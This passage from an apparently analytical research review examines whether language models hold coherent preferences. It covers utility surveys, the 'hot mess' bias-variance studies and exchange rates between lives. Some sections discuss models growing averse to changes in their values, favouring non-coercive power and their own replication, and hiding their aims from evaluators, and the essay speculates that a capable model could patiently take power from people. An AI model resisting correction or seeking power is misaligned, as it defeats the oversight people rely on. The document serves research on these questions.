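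Yamin and colleagues applied a fuller version of this method to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two reasoning settings of GPT-5. The decisions were substantially but imperfectly consistent with a single set of costs. But all the models had difficulty describing the costs that best explained their decisions, and adopting different costs when a prompt specified them. The costs inferred from their decisions described their actions substantially better than the costs they stated.

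A weak link between stated preferences and behaviour might mean that models have no goals worth worrying about, which is roughly how Zhou and Ackerman interpret their null result. But the medical and game results are also consistent with models acting on fairly coherent preferences that differ from the ones they state. If so, surveys of today's models would be a poor guide to a successor's values, and the absence of alarming answers would offer little reassurance.

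### Whether the link strengthens with capability

To extrapolate, we need to know whether more capable models act more on their stated preferences. Slama and colleagues suggest that greater coherence might make models act more on their preferences, or that larger models might become more coherent without their preferences affecting behaviour any more than before. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect in any model they tested, and they did not test the strongest models available, so their results can't settle the question.

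*AI Revealed Preferences* covers 20 models with a wide range of abilities, which had to carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate) and stronger preferences (a correlation of 0.51 with capability). Models also chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference grew with capability.

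Preferences revealed by choosing tasks also seem to become more coherent, though a bias towards options in one position explains some of the trend. For occupational tasks, the correlation with cycle rates weakened to −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero, once the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias. The study didn't compare these choices with utilities from a separate survey, so it supports the claim that coherence rises in a second kind of choice, but not that stated preferences increasingly guide action.

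The closest thing to a test of the link between stated preferences and behaviour is Ren and colleagues' work on AI wellbeing, a follow-up to the 2025 survey. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they compared models' reports about how conversations had gone with the models' later choices between pairs of those conversations. The average correlation across 42 models was 0.47, and the two measures agreed more closely in more capable models. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) notes that the comparison also covered decisions to end a conversation, which are actions as well as answers.

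Some of this convergence could again be due to growing reliability. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) separately objects that which conversations a model prefers is weak evidence of how well it performs tasks or whether it will misbehave in them.

Berg and Kaiser's own experiment suggests that training may matter more than size. They had models write about two meaningless "zones" and altered the models' internal activations in a positive or negative direction while they processed one of them. They then stopped the intervention and asked the model to choose a zone. Models tended to choose a zone associated with the positive direction and avoid one associated with the negative, even when the visible text was identical. The effect was robust in five of seven models. It appeared in Qwen3 14B but not reliably in the larger Qwen3 32B. In the OLMo 2 family, it was nearly absent in the base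 model and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a post-training stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The experiment tested an artificially induced state, not a stated ranking, but it shows that post-training can strengthen the connection between an internal evaluation and a choice.

No published study appears to have tested whether utilities from a survey predict behaviour in separate tasks better as models become more capable. A good test would use models of several sizes from one family, at each stage of post-training. Researchers could fit each model's utilities and then give it tasks in which its answer directly determines which of two ranked outcomes occurs, as in the giraffe bet. They would also need to repeat both measurements to correct for noise.

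## Whether errors become more or less consistent as models improve

The studies discussed so far measured how well a model's choices fit together. Other research measures whether a model that fails a task several times fails in the same way each time. In some experiments, larger models fail less consistently than smaller ones. This need not contradict the 2025 survey, because the two lines of research use "coherence" for different quantities, and the same improvement in a model can make its choices fit together better while making its errors less consistent.

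### The 2023 essay

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal with great consistency. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this because people, who seem to be the smartest animals, sabotage themselves and keep changing their goals. He proposed instead that behaviour tends to become less coherent as intelligence increases, and called this the hot mess theory.

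He tested the idea by surveying 14 people he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four listed 60 entities in all: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence (one of them had also written a list), and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

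The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein took this as a reason to be suspicious of his measurements. He had explained coherence to them in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function accounts for the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how well the entity avoids undermining itself. Someone with many complicated goals might seem incoherent by the first definition but coherent by the third.

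Commenters on LessWrong, discussing the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggested that the raters had really judged simplicity. An oak tree seems coherent because its behaviour is easy to summarise, but an oak that needs water won't pull a lever to get it. The result for organisations may also come from how the list was made. Organisations can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, and those that are neither rarely do. Cleverness and single-mindedness would then tend to be negatively correlated among well-known organisations, even if they were unrelated in general.

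Another commenter argued that even a real correlation would offer little safety, because a person may be far less coherent than an amoeba, but people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for something like this when he suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability rose tenfold while that share halved, the agent would be five times as effective.

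### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and four co-authors replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

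$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0. A score near 1 means nearly all of the error comes from variation between attempts, so averaging many attempts would remove most of the error.

Error incoherence is the ratio of variance to total error, so it can rise even when squared bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20. Its error is 0.50 and its error incoherence is 0.40. If a larger model has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.05, its error is 0.10 but its error incoherence is 0.50.

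On multiple-choice questions, this happens almost automatically. The following calculation is not from the paper. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, which the model picks with probability $p$, and we score each attempt with the Brier score, one of the error measures that Hägele and colleagues use. A wrong answer then costs 2 and a right one costs 0, so the average error is $2p$. The squared bias is $2p^2$ and the variance is $2p(1-p)$, which gives

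$$\text{error incoherence} = \frac{2p(1-p)}{2p} = 1-p.$$

A model's error incoherence on a question equals its accuracy on that question. If training reduces its error rate from 40% to 10%, the variance of its answers falls from 0.48 to 0.18, but its error incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A model that improves evenly on every question in an exam will therefore look more incoherent overall. Its error incoherence falls only if the remaining errors come increasingly from questions it nearly always gets wrong.

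### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included MMLU; GPQA, a harder set of science questions; and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and unit tests check the result. They also asked safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected, and counted the answer a safe system should give as correct.

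Their most robust finding is that error incoherence was higher in groups of questions that a model reasoned about for longer. It was also higher for software repairs that took more actions. On one question about being disconnected, which they chose as an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. A commenter on LessWrong called the result trivial for this reason, since both people and models make more slips on hard tasks. Hard questions can also lead everyone to make the same mistakes, however, so the result is not quite trivial. In the GPQA data, bias rose with reasoning length too, but variance rose faster.

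To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error incoherence was much higher in the longer one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* (2026) objects that this doesn't settle the matter, because on many questions a short argument may be able to make only one or two of the four answers plausible, while a long argument can lead to any of them. The longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. Models may also reason for longer when they are already unsure, in which case the long reasoning doesn't cause the uncertainty.

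To better test whether reasoning length itself matters, Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason more about every question. Error incoherence fell slightly in all the models except Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that longer reasoning doesn't by itself make mistakes more erratic, at least when the developer has trained the model to use the extra reasoning. The correlation between reasoning length and incoherence still helps predict which tasks are likely to produce scattered failures.

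### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. It also rose on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models. Accuracy improved with size throughout, and reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than size did.

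The fall in error incoherence on easy questions may be partly an artifact, because Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer keys contain no mistakes. If a key is wrong, a strong model that gives the true answer every time appears to have an error that is pure bias. As models improve and make fewer real errors, such questions would make up more of the remaining measured errors, and error incoherence would fall. The calculation above suggests that the rise on hard questions may also be partly an artifact, since error incoherence rises when a model goes from usually failing a question to usually passing it.

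The clearest rise came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each trained network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks grew, the average end point approached the bottom of the bowl much faster than the scatter of end points shrank. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

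Hägele and colleagues don't test why this happens, but they suggest that small deviations accumulate over a sequence unless something corrects them. One way to correct them is to average several attempts. When the team did this with o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. A system acting in the world often can't do this, because some actions, such as deleting a customer's database, can't be undone and tried again.

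### What the critics dispute

RobertM, a writer on LessWrong, made the most detailed criticism in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). He first objects to the term "incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" though it would hardly ever make a mistake, and a broken model that always printed the same answer would be perfectly coherent. A co-author of the paper replied that the term had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They later revised their blog post to clarify that the measure concerns only the makeup of a model's errors, and the paper now calls it "error-incoherence".

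RobertM also thinks the paper overstates the effect of size, since coherence was unchanged or increased in larger models in most of the experiments. In the Gemma 3 results, for example, error incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. An author replied that error incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three main settings. But those two are the 2023 survey, which collected opinions, and the artificial task, which used networks with at most 5 million parameters. The results were mixed in the third setting, the only one with actual language models. RobertM is right that this is weak evidence for a rise, though it supports the paper's more modest claim that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate error incoherence.

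The more important dispute is over what the results imply for much more capable systems. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. RobertM answers that the experiments can't support this. The smallest networks in the artificial task missed the bottom of the bowl because they were unable to reach it, so their bias isn't evidence that they were aiming elsewhere. A system that was hiding its aims might also make inconsistent, harmless-looking errors for as long as anyone was measuring them.

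An author defended the extrapolation by arguing that simple measured trends have often continued from small models to large ones, so they should predict a superintelligent system better than thought experiments do. In response to the concern about hidden aims, he said that a deceptive system would consistently achieve an outcome we don't want, which is bias by definition. That is true of the outcomes the system eventually brings about, but if it behaves well throughout a test, the test will contain no such outcomes to count.

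A commenter gave a better argument for the paper's relevance. If models became generally skilled at achieving goals before they acquired the right ones, we would expect them to fail competently and in the same way each time, like a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right when its designers wanted it to collect a coin. Inconsistent failures are some evidence that this hasn't happened. The same commenter considered the paper "extremely weak evidence" that highly capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

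The tasks also leave out one source of consistent error. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: a model's failure to meet its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. They believe this gap was insignificant in their tasks, where the objective was the right answer. Where the gap is significant, they expect it to dominate as models become more capable, because the variance and the first part of the bias would both shrink towards zero. A default successor could have such a gap if its developers had rewarded the wrong thing, and greater capability would then make it better at pursuing that thing.

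### Questions with one sensible answer

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that inconsistent answers often have benign causes, such as an ambiguous question or a model's indifference between the answers. They therefore wrote 175 short, clear questions that either involve high stakes or have an obviously desirable answer. Models could respond in any way, so one that refused every time would count as consistent. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 read 20 of a model's responses together and grouped them into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once.

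If a fraction $p_k$ of the responses falls into group $k$, the incoherence on that question is $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, and each kept to a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues don't claim these models are coherent in general, because they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions.

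Glaring contradictions did appear in models further trained on narrow, mostly harmful material. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible answers when asked 20 times who it was, while the ordinary GPT-4.1 gave the same answer every time. Across the narrowly trained models, the effective number of positions was 1.1 to 2.3 times that of the standard models. Two of the least consistent models had also become noticeably worse at school mathematics, which may explain part of their loss of consistency. All of these models started from GPT-4.1, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain the contrast. In a few trials, mixing ordinary data into the narrow training restored consistency to its original level.

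Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. We would expect this if much of the rise comes from dividing by a shrinking error. However, they overstate the paper's mixed results when they describe it as claiming that coherence declines with size.

### How both findings can be true

The forced-choice surveys measure whether a model's choices agree with one another, and no answer counts as correct. Error incoherence requires a correct answer, because bias is measured against one. A chooser can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. The car buyer who repeats the same preference cycle every time has inconsistent preferences but no variance. A programmer with a perfectly stable ranking of outcomes might break a large program in a different way each time she tries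 to repair it.

The two measures can move in opposite directions even within a single set of choices. If the chooser with a fixed ranking goes from slipping once in ten choices to once in a hundred, her rate of preference cycles drops from 9% to 1%, so her preferences look more coherent. But if we count her ranking as correct, her error incoherence is one minus her error rate, so it rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and her errors look less coherent.

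The findings mostly agree in absolute terms. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models answer more decisively, and Hägele and colleagues note that both bias and variance generally fall as models grow. The disagreement is about what the remaining failures look like, which the preference surveys didn't examine. Those surveys used questions a model can answer with a single letter, whereas Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency in long chains of reasoning and action.

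### What each predicts over long periods

Suppose a very capable system manages a country's power grid for ten years. If the preference trend continues, and if measured preferences guide what the system does, its departures from instructions should mostly be in the same direction. Copies of the system in other countries would err in the same way, and small departures would add up. If error incoherence instead stays high on long tasks, the departures should vary from year to year and from copy to copy. They might cause blackouts, but they wouldn't steadily change the grid to suit the system better. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that these inconsistent failures are less likely to surprise people, because they would be visible at every stage of development.

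The system could also show both patterns at once, with settled aims and erratic execution. Whether its execution stays erratic depends partly on how well it notices and corrects its own mistakes. Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve this, since customers want systems that can finish long projects. One of the paper's authors replied that developers work to reduce total error, and that this work does not directly target how the remaining error divides into bias and variance. Even so, a system that rarely fails at long projects must have little variance in absolute terms, even if variance makes up most of its remaining error.

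To find out which pattern holds, researchers would have to measure preferences and errors in the same models. They could first fit utilities to forced choices made by models of several sizes from one family. Each model would then do a long task that has a clear target and affects outcomes the model has ranked, such as dividing a charity's budget among regions over 200 rounds by a written rule. After 30 or more runs, the researchers could check whether departures from the rule favour the regions the model ranks highly.

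Researchers would have to vary task length separately from difficulty, for example by adding more rounds of the same kind, and should report bias and variance in absolute terms as well as their ratio. If departures towards the preferred regions grew with model size and accumulated over the rounds, the preference trend would matter for long-running systems. We would learn little from the surveys about how such systems fail if the departures were scattered even in models with very orderly survey answers.

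## What the measured preferences contain, and how they differ between models

To predict a later model's values from today's models, we need to know which outcomes today's models rank highly and whether other models, including the next release from the same company, rank them the same way.

Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models have more similar utilities, and that some of those utilities look alarming. For example, GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries several times as highly as lives in others. The broad similarity between models is probably real, but the alarming numbers depend so much on the wording of the question that they are poor evidence about what GPT-4o would do. A short round of training can also change what a model prefers.

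### More capable models agree more

The survey produces a list of 500 utilities for each model, one per outcome. Mazeika and colleagues compared the lists for every pair of models using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Similarity rose substantially with MMLU scores. The researchers also grouped each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU score and calculated how much the group's utilities for the same outcome varied. This variation shrank as scores rose. The pattern held across model families, so it doesn't just reflect similarities between one company's models.

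Some of this rise would appear even if all the models had equally similar preferences, because noisy answers make two models look more different than they are. If two models' true utilities have a correlation of $r_{\text{true}}$, the measured correlation is roughly

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2},$$

where $\rho$ is a model's reliability, the correlation between two independent measurements of its utilities. Suppose the true correlation is always 0.9. Two small models with a reliability of 0.5 will then show a correlation of 0.45, and two large models with a reliability of 0.9 will show one of 0.81. The correlation nearly doubles, though nothing has converged. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly change with the sampling temperature (correlations above 0.99), but they give no such figure for the smallest models and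 don't correct for noise.

But noise can't explain why the most capable models agree so much with each other. Their agreement also extends beyond asteroids and poverty to politics. Mazeika and colleagues measured utilities for 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and plotted the models along the two directions in which their utilities varied most. Most models sat close together, on the left of American politics. People disagree sharply about these policies, so we wouldn't expect models to agree this much just because they are well informed.

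For comparison, Llama 3.3 70B answered as various US politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The same network can therefore produce almost unrelated rankings when it plays different people. The ranking that the capable models share is that of the assistant they play by default, and developers might have trained similar assistants even if the networks have little else in common.

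### How to get an exchange rate from a survey

To compare the value of different lives, Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes in which some number of people from a given country are saved from terminal illness. They estimated a utility for each number, then fitted a curve for each country or other good $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X.$$

Here $N$ is the quantity, $b_X$ is the utility of a single unit (because $\ln 1 = 0$), and $a_X$ determines how quickly utility grows with quantity. The curves often fitted very well, and the researchers dropped the goods whose curves did not.

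An exchange rate comes from setting two of these curves equal. If two goods have the same $a$, then one unit of $X$ is worth

$$\frac{N_Y}{N_X} = \exp\left(\frac{b_X - b_Y}{a}\right)$$

units of $Y$. Suppose $a$ is 0.4 and saving one Japanese person has a utility 0.92 higher than saving one American. One Japanese life is then worth $e^{2.3}$, or about ten, American lives. If the gap were half as large, the rate would be only about 3.2. Because the rate grows exponentially with the gap, a modest change in how often a model picks each option can change the apparent value of a life severalfold. This helps explain why exchange rates shifted so much between writing tasks while rankings hardly moved. If the two goods have different values of $a$, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake, so no single number describes it.

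If the logarithmic curve describes GPT-4o's values, GPT-4o does not count lives equally, even when everyone comes from the same country. On this curve, going from one life saved to ten adds as much utility as going from 100,000 to a million. If we also assume the expected utility property, a model with this curve is indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and a coin toss that saves either one person or a million. Anyone who counts each life equally would take the coin toss, because it saves about 500,000 people on average.

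The national differences attracted more attention. In GPT-4o's utilities, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and one atheist life was worth about ten Christian lives. Lives in Pakistan ranked above lives in China, which ranked above lives in the United States. When the researchers compared years of healthy life instead of lives, GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the same model may deny any preference between countries when asked directly.

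### Objections to the exchange rates

The 2025 study did not test several behaviors that readers might expect from the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. One critic listed some examples. GPT-4o might recommend sacrificing nearly ten Americans in a war to save one Japanese person, weight charities differently depending on whether they save Japanese or American lives, or tolerate more workplace deaths if it ran a company with American employees. Researchers could test all of these in simulated scenarios.

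Another critic reran the released code and argued that GPT-4o may not have understood the question as a choice about whom to save. The question was which of two "observations about the state of the world" the model would prefer, which could mean "Which of these would be better news?" The critic rewrote the options to state what happens to both groups. For example, one option became "600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die," and the other reversed their fates. The table gives the exchange rates with each wording.

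| Exchange rate in GPT-4o's utilities | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but most of the inequality disappeared. On the logarithmic scale used to calculate the rates, the gap in value between Japanese and American lives fell by about 70%, and the gap between atheist and Christian lives fell by about 80%.

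If GPT-4o was comparing pieces of news, some of the remaining differences could be reasonable. In the critic's example, news that a Nigerian has recovered from malaria is simply good, but news that an American has recovered also reveals that an American caught it, which might mean that the disease is spreading in the United States. The study's first author replied that people have terminal illnesses in every country, so the actual questions don't reveal anything similar. That seems right for a single patient, but less obviously right for large numbers of patients.

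He also replied that the survey was always meant to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline. A question that specifies who dies describes different states, so one shouldn't expect the same utilities. This is a fair defence of the method, but it weakens the headline result. If a small change in the described situation can reduce a rate from six to less than two, the study measured GPT-4o's response to one kind of question, not a general value it places on American lives. He added that letting models reason before they answer brings the rates much closer to one. An earlier experiment that gave GPT-4o a neutral option had a similar result.

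The evidence of selfishness has a different weakness, which is that the model may take "you" to mean a person rather than itself. In human writing, "you" nearly always refers to a person, and a model that read it that way would seem to value itself highly while caring little about AIs. In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, the second critic found that the model valued healthy years for "you" far more than for "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)," and valued those more than healthy years for "an AI assistant."

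These objections don't explain why the order of nationalities and religions persisted when the wording changed. GPT-4o does seem to slightly favor some groups over others when it has to answer immediately. But the objections do undermine the inference that a system with a tenfold rate would sacrifice ten people for one.

### Power, copies and changes of value

Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether models prefer outcomes that would make an AI powerful. They scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and distinguished coercive power, which requires physical force, from other kinds. For example, one outcome in the survey was becoming Google's chief technology officer, which presumably gives non-coercive power. They correlated these scores with each model's utilities.

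The correlation with non-coercive power was moderately high and didn't change with MMLU scores. The correlation with coercive power fell as scores rose and was strongly negative in the larger models, except for some capable ones that still favoured coercive power. This is welcome, though it may reflect an aversion to violence more than an aversion to power. Outcomes that give an AI coercive power presumably describe threats or attacks, which developers train chat models to reject. A system could also gain a great deal of control through money or persuasion, and more capable models favour non-coercive power as much as weaker ones do.

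To study preferences about copying, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes in which AIs more or less similar to the model are replicated. They multiplied a similarity score by a score for the amount of replication, so many loosely related copies could count as much as a few exact ones. The models' utilities correlated moderately with this product, with correlations above 50% in some models. They call this work preliminary and don't report a trend with capability.

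The trend most relevant to a successor that nobody could correct is in what they call the corrigibility score. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people change its values. The researchers took pairs of outcomes, such as a fall in poverty and a free kayak, and described a future in which the model's preference between them had reversed. The severity of the reversal is the gap between the two utilities,

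$$\Delta(o_1, o_2) = |U(o_1) - U(o_2)|,$$

and the score is the correlation, across many pairs, between this severity and the utility that the model gives to the reversal itself. The score fell as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as growing opposition to having their values changed, while stressing that it doesn't show current models actively resisting anyone.

But a correlation shows only whether a model's utilities tend to rise or fall as changes become more severe, not whether the model prefers those changes to staying the same. Suppose one model gives "nothing changes" a utility of 0 and three increasingly severe reversals utilities of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. It prefers every reversal to no change, but its score is −1, the lowest possible. Another model gives the same reversals utilities of −2.0, −2.1 and −1.9. It prefers no change to any of them, yet it scores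 0.5 and so counts as much more corrigible.

The score would also fall if models answered more reliably. A small model that answers erratically will have a correlation close to zero whatever its attitude to large reversals. If all models mildly dislike such reversals, that dislike will become visible only as their answers become steadier.

The most severe preference reversals are also mostly terrible for everyone else. Someone who prefers a fall in poverty to an asteroid strike has good reason not to want the opposite preference, and we would worry about anyone who didn't mind the change. The outcomes in the survey describe the changed preference, but not a developer who has found a fault and wants to fix it. To measure the kind of corrigibility that matters for safety, the survey would have to specify who makes the change and why, and include cases where the model's current preference is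 mistaken.

Taken at face value, these trends suggest that more capable models are more averse to coercive power, which is good. They are also more averse to changes to their values, which is dangerous if those values are bad but useful if somebody is trying to corrupt good ones. Their liking for other kinds of power doesn't change. If these trends continued, a far more capable model would avoid force, like influence and resist changes to its values. Such a model could serve people conscientiously, or it could patiently work to take power from them.

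### Growing more human about money and time

The study also measured how models value delayed rewards. They chose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of between one month and five years. From these choices, the researchers calculated how much a future dollar is worth compared with a dollar today, leaving out models whose answers were too inconsistent. A chooser who discounts exponentially multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for every month of delay. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve better, such as

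$$V = \frac{M}{1 + kn},$$

where $M$ is the sum, $n$ the delay in months and $k$ a constant. The hyperbolic fit improved as models became more capable, and the exponential fit got worse. People tend to discount hyperbolically too.

This is in tension with the idea that capable models become more coherent, because hyperbolic discounting makes a chooser's plans inconsistent over time. Suppose $k$ is 0.1. A chooser offered $1,000 now or $1,500 in six months values the later sum at about $938 and takes the $1,000. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $455 and $536, so she plans to wait for the $1,500. When the year has passed, she changes her mind and takes the $1,000. Exponential discounting never produces this reversal. Every question in the study included an immediate payment as one option, so nobody has observed a model reversing its choice this way. But if the fitted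 curve is right, a more capable model could have fewer preference cycles on any one day and still not follow its own plans.

### Nine models that disagree

Some newer evidence seems to contradict the finding that models converge. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, tested nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They gave each model a traveller's age, education and departure airport, and asked for the probability that the traveller would choose each of 300 US airports as a destination. They repeated each question up to 20 times and ran similar tests with restaurants and consumer products.

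Each model quickly settled on its own favourites, but the models' favourites differed. Three Llama models, with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, had the same five most likely destinations in fewer than 13% of cases. Huang and colleagues also compared entire probability distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. For distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m$, it is

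$$JS(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

Disagreement was between 0.36 and 0.50 for pairs of Llama models, compared with 0.13 to 0.33 when the researchers changed the prompt for a single model. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the prompt. Models of different sizes in the Qwen and Mistral families also disagreed, but less.

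The two studies can both be right, because they measured different things. In the 2025 survey, models can score as highly similar by agreeing that poverty is bad and scientific discoveries are good. Huang and colleagues asked about airports, on which people with nearly the same moral views can easily disagree. They also asked what a described traveller would choose, so a model's answer is a guess about someone else's preference rather than a statement of its own.

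Even on a single list, the measures could give opposite impressions. In the earlier example of 50 outcomes with neighbouring blocks of four swapped, the two rankings agree almost perfectly overall but have none of their top four outcomes in common, because the top four in one are fifth to eighth in the other.

This matters for successors because a system powerful enough to choose among many futures would pick from those it ranks highest. Two such systems could agree about almost every ordinary comparison and still build very different worlds. Utility convergence is therefore good evidence that capable models roughly agree on what is better or worse, but weak evidence that they would choose the same future. Repeating the 2025 survey using only outcomes that capable models rank highly would help show how much of the similarity remains.

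The Llama models had different favourites even though models in one family presumably share most of their pretraining data. Shared data, the suggested reason that utilities converge, may therefore be enough for broad agreement, but it evidently doesn't determine the details.

### Later models

The re-measurements published since the 2025 study don't yet show whether successive models from the same developer keep the same preferences. If they do, the preferences of today's models would be a better guide to those of future models.

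In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models. Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. All the others valued white people or men much less than other groups, so the pattern was not unique to GPT-4o. Arctotherium believes xAI deliberately made Grok 4 Fast value lives more equally, though the result alone doesn't show intent. If it did, a developer can remove a preference that its rivals' models share. The objections about wording apply here too, since the method is similar.

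The Center for AI Safety now publishes exchange rates for 2026 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Grok and DeepSeek models. OpenAI has two models with published rates, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, but they can't be used to measure a trend because the questions about countries changed. GPT-4o's questions were about lives saved from illness, while the newer ones are labelled "welcome gain" and "trust good". Someone can trust Denmark with more power than Russia and still value Danish and Russian lives equally, so a difference between the two models' rates could come entirely from the questions.

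To compare preferences across releases, researchers would need to test every model with the same outcomes, wording and reasoning setting, and repeat the measurements to see how much of the variation is noise. They could then compare each model with its predecessor and its competitors. If GPT-5.5's ranking of outcomes resembled Claude Fable 5's more than GPT-4o's, current training practice would matter more than a model's predecessors, and we would learn more about the next generation from how developers now train models than from earlier models.

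### Changing what a model prefers

In the 2025 study, Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B with those of a citizen assembly, a group of people drawn by lot to deliberate on public questions. They simulated the assembly with Llama 3.3 70B, which answered as citizens whose age, occupation, income and other details came from US census data. They randomly assigned each citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans. Six citizens voted on each of 12,746 questions about pairs of outcomes.

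The researchers trained the smaller model on 80% of these questions. If a fraction $p$ of the citizens preferred outcome A, the training minimised

$$-p \log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B),$$

which is lowest when the model picks A with probability $p$. A second term kept the network's internal activations close to their original values, so that it would not lose its general language ability. On the remaining questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In other words, about two-thirds of its disagreements disappeared. Its political bias also shrank visibly on the policy plot.

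That is a large change for about 10,000 training questions, but the test was easier than it may seem. The questions used only 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. If the researchers split the questions at random, the model had already learned the assembly's preferences about nearly every outcome in the test and only had to compare them in new pairs. Testing it on outcomes left out of training would show better whether it had learned the assembly's values or only its scores for these 373 outcomes.

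The assembly is also a doubtful standard. The simulated citizens voted without deliberating. If 60% of citizens favour an outcome, six independent votes will produce a majority against it 18% of the time and a tie 28% of the time. A single model also simulated all the votes, so the experiment showed that one Llama model can be trained to match another's simulation of American opinion. These weaknesses hardly matter for showing that training can change preferences, since any target would do, but they would matter a great deal if a developer used the same method to decide what a successor should value.

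The change may also extend beyond multiple-choice answers. In open-ended questions, the model named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. If the second figure refers to the new utilities, as seems likely, the open-ended answers mostly changed along with the preferences. But those answers were only weakly linked to the model's utilities even before training, and results from an 8-billion-parameter model can't show whether a much more capable one would be as easy to change.

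Post-training also produced the risk tolerance that Buchanan and Foster instilled and Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias in the coin toss, though the base version of GLM-4.5 already responded to improvements in outcomes. This suggests that pretraining teaches a network what people generally consider better and worse, and that post-training selects and strengthens one of the many sets of preferences the network could express.

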